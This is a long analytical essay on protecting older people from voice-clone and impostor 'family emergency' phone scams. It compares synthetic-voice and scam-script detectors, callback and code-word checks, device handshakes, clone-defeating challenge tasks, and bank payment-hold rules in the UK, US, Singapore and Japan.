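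Content filters can stop a general-purpose model from analysing raw audio of a scam call. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), transcripts gave better results than audio, mainly because the models' filters blocked recordings with swearing, intimidation or police impersonation, which are common in real scams. Transcripts corrected by a native speaker worked no better than uncorrected ones, which is encouraging for live calls, where nobody can correct the transcript. The study used only 100 calls.

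### Detection on the phone itself

South Korean carriers already offer both kinds of detection. LG Uplus added a forged-voice detector, Anti-DeepVoice, to its call assistant ixi-O on 30 June 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*, the company trained it on about 3,000 hours of calls. The detector checks for unnatural pronunciation and unusual frequency patterns, needs about five seconds of speech, and shows a pop-up warning if it classifies the voice as synthetic. It runs on the phone, so the customer's information stays there.

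A month later, the rival carrier KT launched a service that analyses the conversation, tests for synthetic speech, and compares the caller's voice with the National Forensic Service's recordings of known phone fraudsters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*. KT has also agreed with the Korean banks' federation to pass on warnings so that a bank can watch an account or block a withdrawal after a suspicious call.

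Google's Scam Detection checks calls for speech patterns associated with fraud, using a version of its Gemini model that runs on the phone. The phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it elsewhere. The feature is off by default, runs only on calls the phone has identified as potential scams, and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. Excluding contacts protects the privacy of family conversations, but it also means the feature can miss a scammer who imitates a relative's voice and appears to call from that relative's number. The phone network's signalling protocols have no built-in way to authenticate the calling number, as Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robocalls*. If the call to Brightwell displayed her daughter's number, as WFLA reported, and that number was in her contacts, Scam Detection would not have examined it. FOX 13 reported that the number was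 unfamiliar, in which case Scam Detection could have examined the call.

A detector that runs on a mobile phone also doesn't help someone who uses a landline. Ribbon Communications has announced a detector that runs inside the telephone network, but customers are not expected to begin laboratory trials until early 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Ribbon brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection*.

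A more ambitious design keeps the user off the line until software has questioned the caller. In *Robot Operator*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) connected a small humanoid robot to an agent that answers internet calls for its owner. GPT-4o talks to the caller and tries to find out what the call is about, while speech recognition transcribes the conversation. The system picks out sentences containing words such as "police", "money" or "bank" and assigns each to one of four groups, three of which it treats as fraudulent. If at least half of the sentences from a three-minute period fall into those three groups, the robot says "Fraud warning" three times. Otherwise its screen shows "Call is safe".

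There are good reasons not to trust that message. Liu and colleagues report no test of the system's accuracy. They formed the four groups from 1,217 sentences in online posts about fraud, and the "safe" group consists of advice on verifying suspicious messages rather than ordinary phone calls. The system could therefore label a scammer "safe" if he avoids the listed words. GPT-4o is also instructed to stall, on the assumption that the caller is a scammer, so a real granddaughter at a police station might use her only phone call talking to a machine.

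### Four calls

The table applies both kinds of detector to four calls that a grandmother might receive.

| Call | Forged-voice detector | Scam-script detector |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of her granddaughter asks for bail money in cash | Probably alerts, if the clone speaks for long enough | Probably alerts |
| A human impostor tells the same story | Stays silent | Probably alerts |
| Her real grandson needs bail money | Usually stays silent | Probably gives a false alarm |
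| Her real niece, who has lost her speech to illness, calls through a synthetic voice | Gives a false alarm | Stays silent unless the niece urgently needs money |

Detection works best on the call from the cloned granddaughter. Even here, the clone may speak only briefly before a human "attorney" takes over, as in the Dover script, leaving the forged-voice detector little synthetic speech to analyze. The scam-script detector gains evidence as the attorney talks about bail, cash and what not to tell the bank. If the forged-voice detector missed 24 percent of such calls and the script detector missed 10 percent, and their errors were unrelated, only about 2 percent would get past both. In practice, a bad line can both hide the traces of synthesis and garble the transcript, so the detectors would probably fail together more often than that.

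A forged-voice detector does not help the grandmother when an impostor uses their own voice, because it correctly raises no alarm at human speech. It may even do harm if she takes the lack of an alarm as proof that the caller is her granddaughter. The earlier ratios of 4 and 8 assumed that every impostor uses a clone. If half of them use their own voices, the ratios fall to between 1.6 and 1.8, not much better than her own ear. KT's comparison with known fraudsters could help, but only against criminals whose voices the police already have.

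A grandson who really needs bail is the hardest case for a scam-script detector. He is upset, mentions the police, and wants money today. Shen and colleagues found that false alarms clustered around identity checks, financial information and urgent decisions, and his call may contain all three. Waiting for more of the conversation corrected the false alarm on the flight call because the later turns made its purpose clear. Waiting is less likely to help the grandson, because the later turns of his call contain an amount and instructions for paying it.

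A good language model could look for finer differences between real calls and scams. A real grandson can name the jail and let his grandmother call it back, and he is unlikely to send a courier for the cash. An alarm based on these details would be much more useful than one based on the word "bail". The details can still mislead, because a real grandson may, like a scammer, beg her not to tell his parents, and a scammer can name a real jail.

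The forged-voice detector should usually not flag a genuine caller, but the caller's phone could cause a false alarm. Many phones and call services use neural networks to remove background noise, and these can leave traces like those of a speech generator. *AUDDT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing detectors, reports that one detector labelled 82 percent of real speech recordings fake after software had cleaned them up. King expects the problem to spread as internet call services adopt neural compression.

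The niece's call shows why better accuracy cannot solve every problem. People who are about to lose their speech, for example to motor neurone disease, can record their voice beforehand and have a company build a synthetic version. A perfect forged-voice detector would correctly identify the niece's speech as synthetic every time she called, but the assistant would be wrong to treat that as a sign of fraud. The family could tell the assistant to expect a synthetic voice from her number, but a criminal who spoofed that number and cloned her voice would then benefit from the exception.

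### Synthetic, suspicious or someone else

A forged-voice detector estimates whether a voice is synthetic, and a scam-script detector estimates whether a conversation is a scam. Neither identifies the caller, and the grandmother needs to know whether the person asking for money is her grandchild. Detecting a synthetic voice doesn't settle this, since one of the four calls comes from a stranger speaking in a human voice and another comes from a relative using a synthetic one.

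Speaker recognition software checks identity by comparing a voice with earlier recordings of a known person. Clones can fool it, as they fool relatives, because they sound like that person. In Univaso and San Segundo's test of a system that Argentine forensic laboratories use, the equal error rate was 6 percent with genuine recordings and 20 percent when the system had to tell real speakers from their clones. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) found a similar problem with experienced examiners. Their likelihood ratios for "same speaker" could overlap for modern clones and genuine recordings, because their method measured resemblance to the speaker and had no separate calibrated test for synthetic speech.

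An assistant could require that the caller's voice match the granddaughter's and be judged human. This would stop many human impostors and many clones. However, the family would have to supply recordings in advance, which gives up part of the advantage of needing no preparation, and the niece would still fail. A criminal could also pass both checks by playing a few seconds of the granddaughter's real voice, taken from a video, before a human accomplice comes on the line.

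## The case for checking identity through a separate channel

A check through a separate channel, one the caller did not choose, can establish who is calling, which neither kind of detector can do. Suppose a mother gets a call from a sobbing woman who says she is her daughter and is at a police station. If the mother rings the number she has always had for her daughter, and her daughter answers from her desk at work, the caller is a fraud, whether the voice was a clone or an accomplice's. The check also works for the niece who speaks through a synthetic voice, because a call to her own number reaches her.

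An assistant should check identity through a separate channel because an impostor can supply the voice, the number on the screen, the callback number and the supposed attorney who takes over the call. None of these can confirm that the others are genuine. A phone number saved years ago, a secret agreed in person and a key stored on a relative's phone were all set up before the call. To defeat any of these checks, the impostor must have stolen or learned something in advance, and he must do so again for each family.

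Consumer advice now follows the same rule. After the FTC warned in November 2026 about cloned voices and faked appearances, Huffman (2026) told readers in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* to pause and verify such requests through a phone number or app they already trust.

Frightened people seldom check a caller's identity through a separate channel. Callers told Jennifer DeStefano that they had kidnapped her 15-year-old daughter, and she believed them until she learned that the girl was safe on a ski trip. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in which she asked how often anyone stops a loved one in despair to validate their identity and answered, "more than likely, never". The main reason to give the job to an assistant is that it can check every urgent request without panicking or feeling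 rude.

### Calling back

Caller ID spoofing changes only the number shown on an incoming call. An outgoing call to that number still goes to the real subscriber, so an impostor can't answer it unless he has the daughter's phone or has tricked her carrier into moving her number to his own phone. If the daughter picks up, her mother learns the truth within a minute. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* advises people to hang up and call the stored number even if the caller begs them to stay on the line.

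Scammers write their scripts to prevent this check. A story about a confiscated phone, like the one Brightwell heard, discourages the call and explains why nobody would answer it. An unanswered call can then seem to confirm the story. Suppose the daughter misses 40 percent of calls on an ordinary working day, and could not answer at all if the police really had her phone. An unanswered call is then 2.5 times as likely if the story is true, and would lower a 50 percent suspicion of a scam to 29 percent.

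If the relative doesn't answer, an assistant should treat the check as incomplete, because a scammer can choose when to call. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's website, warns that scammers may watch social media and strike when the relative is abroad and not checking their phone. When the daughter is on a long flight, her phone will go unanswered whether or not the story is true, so her silence is not evidence either way.

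The next step is to call another relative or a friend. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* recommends this even if the caller asked for secrecy, and especially if the person supposedly in trouble can't be reached. The second relative doesn't have to know anything about an accident. A son-in-law who can see his wife in the garden can confirm that she is safe. Asking him "Do you know where Nina is?" reveals much less than "Has Nina been arrested?", which matters if the caller really is Nina and wanted to tell her husband herself.

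An assistant can message several relatives while the scammer keeps the victim talking. If an assistant had texted Deborah Del Mastro's daughter in the first minute, Del Mastro might not have spent five hours following the scammer's orders.

Callers also pose as police officers, lawyers and doctors, partly so that the victim has an official to speak to instead of the relative. The assistant can ask which station or hospital is involved, find its public number independently and ring the switchboard. It must not use a number that the caller provides. This check can take longer than expected, because a recent arrest may not yet be in the records and a hospital may refuse to discuss a patient with a stranger. If the station or hospital says in the first hour that it has nobody by that name, that is therefore only weak evidence that the caller is lying. Even if the station confirms the arrest,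 the man offering to collect the bail may not work for the court.

If the assistant can't reach anyone to confirm the caller's identity, it can tell the caller to ask someone else for help. In a comment on a March 2023 FTC alert, a reader named Sue described two calls that sounded just like her grandson. She told the caller to call his parents for help and hung up. This response doesn't help an impostor, and it does little harm to a real grandson whose parents can be reached.

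### Code words

If a family picks its code word at random from a list of 2,000, an impostor who has the list but doesn't know the word has a 1 in 2,000 chance, or 0.05 percent, of guessing it in one try. Three tries would raise that to 0.15 percent, so an assistant should allow only one or two. Using two randomly picked words would cut the chance of guessing correctly in one try to 1 in 4 million.

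Families who choose a word they like get less protection than this. If an impostor can narrow the options to 20 pet names, streets and nicknames, a single guess has a 5 percent chance of being right. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises against using pet names and birthdays.

Forgetting a code word is still a bigger problem than an impostor guessing it. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the voice-clone listening tests, told Scientific American that he likes code words because they are simple and hard to subvert, "assuming the callers have the clarity of mind to remember to ask". He and his wife have one, and he suggests that couples quiz each other now and then because they rarely use the word. An assistant can ask for the word, but the daughter still has to remember it, possibly after a car crash.

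How much a right or wrong answer proves depends on how often real relatives remember the word. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent would. A correct answer is then 1,400 times as likely to come from a relative as from someone guessing, and would lower a 90 percent suspicion of fraud to less than 1 percent. Failing to give the word is much weaker evidence, because 30 percent of relatives would fail too, along with nearly all impostors. An impostor is only about 3.3 times as likely to fail as a relative, so a failure would raise a 50 percent suspicion of fraud to 77 percent, and a 10 percent suspicion to 27 percent.

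Some official advice treats a correct word and a forgotten one as equally conclusive. *AI Voice Scams* (2024), a leaflet from the City of Bloomington, Minnesota, tells people, "If they don't know the word, hang up!" On the assumption above, this would mean hanging up on three in ten real relatives. The leaflet also tells people to contact the relative directly, which would reach some of them, but not a daughter whose phone really is in a police locker. The assistant should treat a correct word as strong proof, but a forgotten one only as a reason to move on to the next check.

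Families can also reveal their shared secrets by accident. When a Scientific American editor proposed a question that only her relatives could answer, one of them immediately typed the answer into a group text. Anyone who later got into the thread could have found it, so the family had to start again. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends sharing a secret word in person or over an encrypted channel, using a different one for each group, and changing it if anyone posts even a hint online.

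A spoken word is also exposed each time someone uses it. An impostor could call the daughter in her mother's cloned voice, ask her for the word, and then use it on the mother an hour later. The person receiving a request should ask for the word and never say it, and the family should replace it after any call in which a stranger may have heard it. An assistant that stores the word must follow the same rule and refuse to give hints such as the first letter.

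A code that changes avoids the problem of reuse. Another Scientific American editor, Ben Guarino, linked his phone and his brother's to the same authenticator app, which shows both of them the same six-digit number for a short time. When one brother asks for the number, the other reads out the first three digits and the one who asked replies with the last three, so each confirms the other's identity. A guess at three digits succeeds 1 time in 1,000, which is more often than a guess at the random word. But an eavesdropper learns nothing he can use the next day. The method fails if the brother in trouble has lost his phone.

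Personal questions need no preparation, and a panicking relative is less likely to forget the answer than a code word. The FTC suggests asking "What kind of dog do you have?" or where the person spent last Thanksgiving. But on the same page, the FTC warns that scammers may know details about the family from social media or a hacked email account, and people often photograph their dogs and Thanksgiving dinners. Some answers are also easy to guess, and families don't usually keep them secret as they would a code word. An assistant with access to family messages could choose a more obscure question, such as what the daughter brought back from her mother's house on Sunday, but that gives poor protection against someone who has read the same messages.

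*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on six focus groups with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. Many said they had already created code words with their families. This is evidence that people are willing to adopt code words, but not that they work. There appears to be no published test of how many relatives remember the word months later or under stress, or of how many recipients remember to ask for it. Staged calls like those of Sharevski and colleagues would be a natural way to test both.

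### Phones that identify each other

Google's device handshake doesn't require users to remember anything. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) announced it on 2 June. When a saved contact calls, the contact's phone sends a silent confirmation to the recipient's phone over an encrypted messaging link. If someone has spoofed the number, no confirmation arrives, and the recipient's phone then queries the contact's real phone. If the reply shows that the contact's phone is not making a call, the recipient's phone displays a warning that advises hanging up.

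The handshake does not use the caller's voice. Android Authority, a technology site, points out that it also needs no support from the telephone network, unlike carriers' digital signatures. The feature is on by default and covers calls that appear to come from saved contacts, which Google's scam detector and call screening both skip.

A warning from the handshake is strong evidence of spoofing, but the absence of a warning can mean several things:

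| Incoming call | What the handshake can establish |
|---|---|
| A scammer spoofs the daughter's number while her phone is on and connected | Her phone replies that it is not calling, and a warning appears |
| A scammer spoofs her number while her phone is off or out of range | Nothing, because her phone cannot reply |
| A scammer calls from an unfamiliar number and says the police took her phone | Nothing, because there is no contact's phone to query |
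| A thief calls from the daughter's unlocked phone | The call comes from her device, so it passes |
| The daughter has an iPhone or calls from a landline | Nothing, because both people need Google's phone app |

Both phones must also run Android 12 or later, with Google's contacts and messages apps and the RCS messaging standard. Lynch and colleagues point out that RCS is open, so other manufacturers could build the same check. Until they do, an assistant has to keep track of which relatives the check covers, and it must never present a call as verified just because no warning appeared. The case in the third row is the hardest to fix, because scammers who can no longer spoof a contact can switch to the story about the confiscated phone.

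*CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that needs no data connection because it hides proof of the caller's identity in the sound of the call. Two contacts share a secret key in advance. During a call, the recipient's phone sends a challenge, and the caller's phone combines it with the key to compute a reply that nobody without the key could produce. Software adds both messages to the speech as tiny changes, one bit every 40 milliseconds. Each call has a new challenge, so a recording of an old reply won't work.

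The system authenticated genuine callers 99.2 percent of the time on clean audio and more than 95 percent under common distortions, and it accepted no attacker who lacked the key. However, it took 63 seconds on average, mainly because the hidden channel carries only 25 bits a second. A minute is acceptable before a bank transfer, but a scammer can tell most of his story in that time. Both people must also have installed the system beforehand, and a daughter calling from a police station's phone would not have her key.

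### Sounds and gestures that clones render badly

In a challenge-and-response test, the recipient asks the caller to do something that is easy for a person but hard for software to imitate live, such as whispering the next sentence or saying it with a hand cupped over their mouth. A scammer using voice conversion, which turns his speech into the daughter's, can follow the instruction, but the software may garble the result.

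Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, tested 20 such tasks. They recorded 100 people performing them and used an open-source voice converter called FreeVC to produce 1.6 million clones. Software then gave each recording a degradation score:

$$M = \frac{1}{3}\left[(1-C) + W + \left(1-\frac{R}{5}\right)\right]$$

Here C is 1 if the speaker seems to have performed the task and 0 otherwise, W measures how much of the sentence was lost, and R is an estimate, on a five-point scale, of how natural the speech sounds. When the task was to speak with hands cupped over the mouth, real speakers averaged 0.09 and clones averaged 0.46.

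On ordinary speech, the score ranked a random clone as more degraded than a random real recording only 56 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With the ten best tasks, the figure rose to 88.7 percent. Cupping the mouth reached 97 percent and whispering 92, but clapping reached only 51. People who tried to speak while holding their nose often failed to do it recognisably. Human listeners, tested on a set of unusually good clones, were right 72.6 percent of the time alone and 79.4 percent when they could also see the software's verdict. Each test took the caller about six seconds.

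The tests may work less well in a family emergency. Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial cloning products such as ElevenLabs, and they left callers with speech impediments to future work. A sobbing or injured daughter may whisper badly or refuse to whisper. Like forged-voice detection, the tests also miss a human accomplice, who can whisper when asked. Mittal and colleagues designed their tests mainly for call centres, and write that families can often stop these scams with simpler precautions, such as calling back.

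The tests also go out of date. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) introduced the idea for phone calls, and its tasks worked against the voice converters of the time. About a year later, Mittal and colleagues found that six of the nine tasks no longer worked against the voice converter FreeVC. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports that live voice conversion now takes less than a tenth of a second and preserves the speaker's emotion and rhythm. This leaves little delay for a recipient to notice, and tests that rely on a sad or happy tone will probably be among the next to fail.

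Mittal and colleagues expect that some task will always defeat voice clones, because the software does not model the physics of a human throat. Even if they are right, a family would still need to know which task currently works. The other weakness they identify is a lack of unusual speech in the training data, which developers can fix by recording more whispering. The only measured replacement cycle is about a year, so an assistant could use such tests only if its maker kept testing them against new cloning tools, and families should not memorise one as a permanent rule.

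Video tests have the same problem. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests switching to a video call, since a scammer is less likely to have prepared a fake face as well as a fake voice, but it still recommends asking for the code word. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much gestures help a detector spot a fake face. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 behind a face swap from one of two tools. While they sat still, the detector rated a random fake session as more likely to be fake than a random genuine one 87.8 percent of the time. This rose to 98.8 percent when the researchers averaged the detector's scores over a random series of gestures.

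Asking people to cover part of their face with a hand, a familiar trick for exposing fake video, worked less well against a tool called FaceFusion than asking them to sit still (84 percent against 91). The researchers had switched on FaceFusion's optional mask, which keeps hands and other objects in front of the forged face, but they did not run the same test without it, so they can't be sure that it was the cause. Their complete system wrongly accepted 2 of the 72 fake sessions and wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones. A one-in-nine chance of rejecting a real daughter is too high for a video test to be the only check on a caller's identity.

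### An urgent call from start to finish

Suppose an assistant answers the phone for an 81-year-old woman and can send messages, place calls and make payments for her. Her daughter, Nina, has given it phone numbers for herself, her husband and her brother, and the family has a code word. At 2:10 one afternoon, a woman calls in tears from an unfamiliar number. She says she is Nina, she has hit a cyclist, the police have her phone, and she needs $8,000 for bail by five o'clock. The caller begs the older woman not to tell Nina's husband.

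Refusing calls from unfamiliar numbers would have avoided the problem, but some focus-group participants who ignored all unknown callers had missed urgent medical messages. The assistant therefore takes the call and immediately tells the mother that someone claiming to be Nina needs help and that it is checking. It tells the caller that it will confirm the story before doing anything about money, and asks where she is being held. It keeps the line open while it checks because, if the caller is Nina, she might not get a second call.

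| Time | Route | Result | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | Device handshake | No information, because the number is not a contact's | Nothing on this call |
| 2:11 | Code word | The caller says she can't think | The right word would make an impostor very unlikely |
| 2:12 | Call and text to Nina's saved number | Voicemail | Nina answering from work would expose the fraud |
| 2:13 | Calls and texts to her husband and brother | No answer from either | Either might know where she is |
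| 2:16 | The police station's public number | A recorded message | The desk might confirm that it is holding her |

The assistant starts with the checks that take seconds, and messages the family members at the same time instead of waiting for each one to reply. It does not ask the caller to whisper or cup her mouth, because a human impostor could pass that test and a real woman in distress could fail it.

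After six minutes, the assistant has learned almost nothing. Under the earlier assumptions, the forgotten code word multiplies the odds of fraud by 3.3 and Nina's silence divides them by 2.5. If the assistant first put the chance of fraud at 50 percent, it now puts it at 57 percent. The missed calls to her husband and brother, and the recorded message at the station, add little either way. More arithmetic won't produce a decision, so the assistant needs a rule for what to do when it can't tell whether a request is fraudulent.

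The sensible rule is to send no money until one of the routes succeeds. Cash given to a courier is probably gone if the story is false, whereas if it is true, waiting means a longer and unpleasant stay in a police station for Nina, which her family can still fix by paying the court or jail directly. The assistant holds any payment, tells the mother exactly whom it has tried, and keeps trying. It asks her who else might know where Nina is, perhaps a colleague or a neighbour. It can also offer the caller help that a thief couldn't use, such as finding a lawyer through a public directory or asking a relative to drive to the station.

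At 2:40, Nina's husband might ring back to say that she is in a meeting with her phone switched off. The assistant would then put him through to the mother, because he would reassure her more easily than a message on a screen. Or the desk sergeant might confirm that Nina is in custody. The assistant would then ask the station how to pay the bail and use only that method, even if the first caller had offered to send a driver. The same applies if the caller had given the right code word, because the real Nina could be passing on the demands of someone who has deceived or threatened her.

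### Users who are deaf, blind or forgetful

Each of these checks assumes abilities that some users lack, so an assistant needs more than one way to perform it. A deaf person may know relatives by their faces and the way they text. She may also take phone calls through a relay service, where an operator reads her typed words aloud and types the other person's reply. A sound challenge would be useless on such a call because the operator's voice would always pass. A text to a saved number works well, and so does a code word, provided nobody leaves it in the message thread. Someone who signs on video often moves her hands in front of her face, and the detector did worst against FaceFusion in that situation.

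Blind users have trouble with checks that rely on sight. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to US government services, using 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 people. Selfies, photographs of documents and on-camera liveness tests often forced them to depend on someone else, who could then see their private information. They also cite earlier research in which security warnings appeared as unlabeled pop-ups, which give a screen reader little to read out. Google's fake-call warning appears on the screen, so it needs a spoken version, preferably one that only the user hears. A spoken warning would also help many sighted people, who can't see the screen while holding the phone to their ear.

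For a forgetful user, the assistant should remember as much as possible. It can keep the code word and compare the caller's answer, so the user never has to know the word and can't be talked into revealing it. It can also keep a record of what it has checked. Suppose a caller claims at two o'clock that Nina has been in an accident, and the assistant finds that the story is false. If a "police officer" rings about the same accident at four, the user may have forgotten the first call, but the assistant can remind her that Nina is safe and ring Nina again.

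Sometimes the forgetful person is the one calling. A husband with early dementia who is lost in town may forget the code word and give a confused account of where he is, yet he may still need money for a taxi. Calling him back on his own phone would identify him without testing his memory, and the assistant could then pay the taxi company directly.

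## The case for holding the payment and consulting a second person

After six minutes of checks, the assistant still didn't know whether the woman on the phone was Nina, but Nina's mother had lost nothing because no money had left her account. This is the basic argument for a payment hold, a delay during which someone can check or cancel a transfer. The assistant may never find out who is calling, but it controls when its own payments go out. If the money never leaves, the scam fails, whether the caller is a voice clone, an accomplice or the real Nina passing on a criminal's demands.

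A delay also works against the scammer's method, which is to keep the mother frightened and away from other people until she pays. By the next morning, Nina will probably have read her messages. If she really is in custody, the police station's records will probably show it by then, and the family can confirm the story and pay. *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) from FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, similarly argues that a short delay gives a firm time to talk to the customer away from the scammer's influence.

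### Which payments can be recalled

A hold is worth most when nobody can get the money back afterwards.

| Payment | Chance of getting it back | Last point at which someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Fair: the cardholder can dispute the charge, and the card issuer may reverse it | Before the assistant enters the card details |
| Ordinary bank transfer or wire | Poor: the bank can ask for the money back, but this usually works only while it is still in the recipient's account | Before the bank sends it |
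| Instant transfer | Very poor: the money arrives within seconds and can move on just as fast | Before the user or assistant confirms it |
| Cryptocurrency | Very poor: no operator can reverse the transfer, though an exchange may freeze coins that reach it | Before the coins leave the user's wallet |
| Gift card | Very poor: the issuer can at best freeze what the scammer has not yet spent | Before the user reads out the code |
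| Cash to a courier | Almost none, unless the police catch the courier | Before the user hands it over |

American law also gives people who send money abroad 30 minutes to cancel, provided nobody has collected or deposited it. That would have been little help to Deborah Del Mastro. She followed her caller's orders for five hours, so the 30 minutes to cancel any transfer she made early in the call would have run out while she still believed the story.

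Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, even when the transfer cannot be reversed. US law has no equivalent general rule for transfers customers make themselves, so holding a payment matters more for an American user than for a British user whose bank would refund her.

The assistant should therefore be strictest with the payments that are hardest to recover. Some requests for these payments are legitimate, since people wire deposits on houses and some courts accept cash bail. The Senate Aging Committee's description of a request for a gift card, wire transfer, cryptocurrency or cash as "a near-universal indicator of fraud" is therefore too strong as a general rule. However, courts do not send drivers to collect bail, and police stations do not accept gift cards.

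An assistant can't put a hold on cash, so it could not have stopped Sharon Brightwell's withdrawal. If her bank offered either service, her family could have asked it beforehand to lower her withdrawal limit or to call one of them about large withdrawals. An assistant that saw the bank's notification of the $15,000 withdrawal could have messaged her daughter at once. Brightwell still had to pack the money in a box and wait for the driver, so her daughter may have had time to answer.

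### Holds that already exist

Several countries already let a bank, a brokerage firm or the police delay a customer's payments. The table draws on HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* for the UK, FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* for the US, and the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) for Singapore. Japanese banks have mostly set their own limits, so the Japan row describes a typical policy.

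| Country | Trigger | Longest hold | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment | To the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order | The payer's bank | The bank finishes its enquiries, or the time runs out |
| US (brokerage accounts) | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting, or will try to exploit, a customer who is 65 or over or who cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment | 15 business days, plus 10 if an internal review supports the belief, plus 30 if the firm has also reported it to a state authority or court | A designated supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer at the firm | The firm, a regulator or a court ends it, or it expires |
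| Singapore | Reasonable belief that the person will send or hand money to a scammer, or borrow for one, after other attempts to convince them have failed | 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days | A police officer | The police cancel it, an appeal succeeds, or it expires |
| Japan (cash-machine transfers) | The customer is about 70 or over and has not made such a transfer for some years | No fixed end | The bank | The customer asks at a branch |

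In most cases, a British bank must get a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments. To delay a payment further, the bank must have found grounds for suspicion by that deadline. It must also tell the customer about the delay and why it is happening, and pay any charges or interest the delay costs her, even if it never sends the payment. It can use the time to contact her or an "other relevant third party", which could include a relative. According to guidance from the FCA (2024), the UK's financial regulator, the government introduced the power to delay payments as support for the refund rule.

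The British power has two limits in a family emergency. It covers only sterling transfers within the UK that the payer starts herself, so it would not stop a card payment, a cash withdrawal or a wire to Mexico. It also allows a delay of four business days, so a payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday, too late for a daughter who needs bail that afternoon.

FINRA's rule allows holds of up to 55 business days (11 weeks) but does not require them. In FINRA's 2020 survey, 53 percent of the firms that responded had been unable to resolve a disputed withdrawal within 25 business days. Because investigations can take longer than the rule allows, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in August to approve holds of up to 145 business days for older and impaired customers. It also requested a "speed bump" of up to 10 business days for customers of any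 age. The American Securities Association, a trade group, supports short delays but warns that long ones could lock older people out of their own accounts (InvestmentNews, *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, 2026).

Singapore's restriction orders go furthest. An order blocks transfers, cash machines and credit at the country's seven main retail banks, so it can stop some of the cash payments that an assistant cannot. The person must then apply to the police for money to live on. Appeals go to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal. The police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). One had been lifted early, two had run through all five extensions, and nine were still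 in force.

The Singapore news site Mothership (2026) reports that police restricted a woman's accounts on 10 July 2025 after she had been sending money to a scammer posing as Elon Musk. One of her daughters called the order the best thing that had ever happened to the family and said that, without it, her 83-year-old father might not have been able to have heart surgery. She said her mother still didn't realise she had been scammed. Parliament has since widened the system. *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Sun, 2026) reports that a new bill passed on 9 September, and the *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) also lets civilian specialists issue orders.

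A six-month hold may be reasonable for someone who goes on believing a scammer for that long. A family emergency scam usually fails as soon as the real relative answers the phone, so an assistant needs to hold the payment for only hours, or a day at most. In The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025), Singapore's state minister for home affairs says the police should impose or lift account freezes within hours, not days.

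The Japanese limits differ from the other three because they don't depend on anyone suspecting fraud. Scammers in Japan often direct older people to a cash machine and talk them through a transfer by phone. A customer who never makes such transfers loses little if the machine refuses one, and a clerk at the counter can ask what the money is for. A caller can't get past the limits with a convincing voice or story. However, the limits single out customers by age, which is a poor guide to who is at risk. An assistant that can see how its user normally pays could set the same kind of limit from her habits alone.

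### Setting the rules for an assistant

An assistant's hold is much weaker than these. It can decline to send a payment, but the user can still open her banking app or drive to the branch, and a persistent scammer will tell her to. The assistant's authority to hold a payment also comes only from her. She can grant it through a standing instruction, a rule she sets when calm for how the assistant must treat later requests, including her own. FINRA notes that some brokerage firms already do something similar, holding suspicious payments under terms their customers accepted when they opened the account.

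Suppose Nina's mother lets her assistant pay new recipients up to $500 without waiting. The limit should apply to the total over a week, because otherwise 11 payments of less than $500 could add up to the $5,400 that Del Mastro wired. If she never buys cryptocurrency or gift cards, she can set the limit for those to zero.

Her regular bills should go through as usual. FINRA likewise proposes that firms restricting a whole account would have to let legitimate payments through and could stop only those they have reason to suspect. In Singapore, a member of parliament has asked about replacing case-by-case applications with transaction limits or protected bill payments. The assistant should recognise a regular recipient by account number, not by name. Otherwise a scammer could ask the mother to pay "Nina" at an account Nina has never used.

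For any payment over the limit, a wait of 24 hours would usually give relatives time to finish work, land or wake up. The wait should end as soon as one of them settles whether the request is genuine. Naming several contacts shortens the wait. If each misses 40 percent of calls, as assumed earlier for Nina, the chance that nobody answers the first round is 40 percent with one contact and 6 percent with three. The real gain is smaller because relatives are often unavailable at the same time, for example at a wedding.

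The mother could also require a second person to approve payments above a higher amount, such as $5,000. This protects her even if the caller has convinced her, but it gives someone else control over her money. She could instead have the assistant only notify that person, who could then talk to her during the wait.

Because some emergencies are real, the assistant can release a payment early if it has confirmed the story through a channel the caller does not control and has found the recipient's payment details independently, as it would when paying Nina's bail directly to the court. The same conditions work when a hospital abroad asks for a deposit before treatment. When the mother sets up the hold, she should know that it will delay a payment someone urgently needs if neither the hospital nor the family answers.

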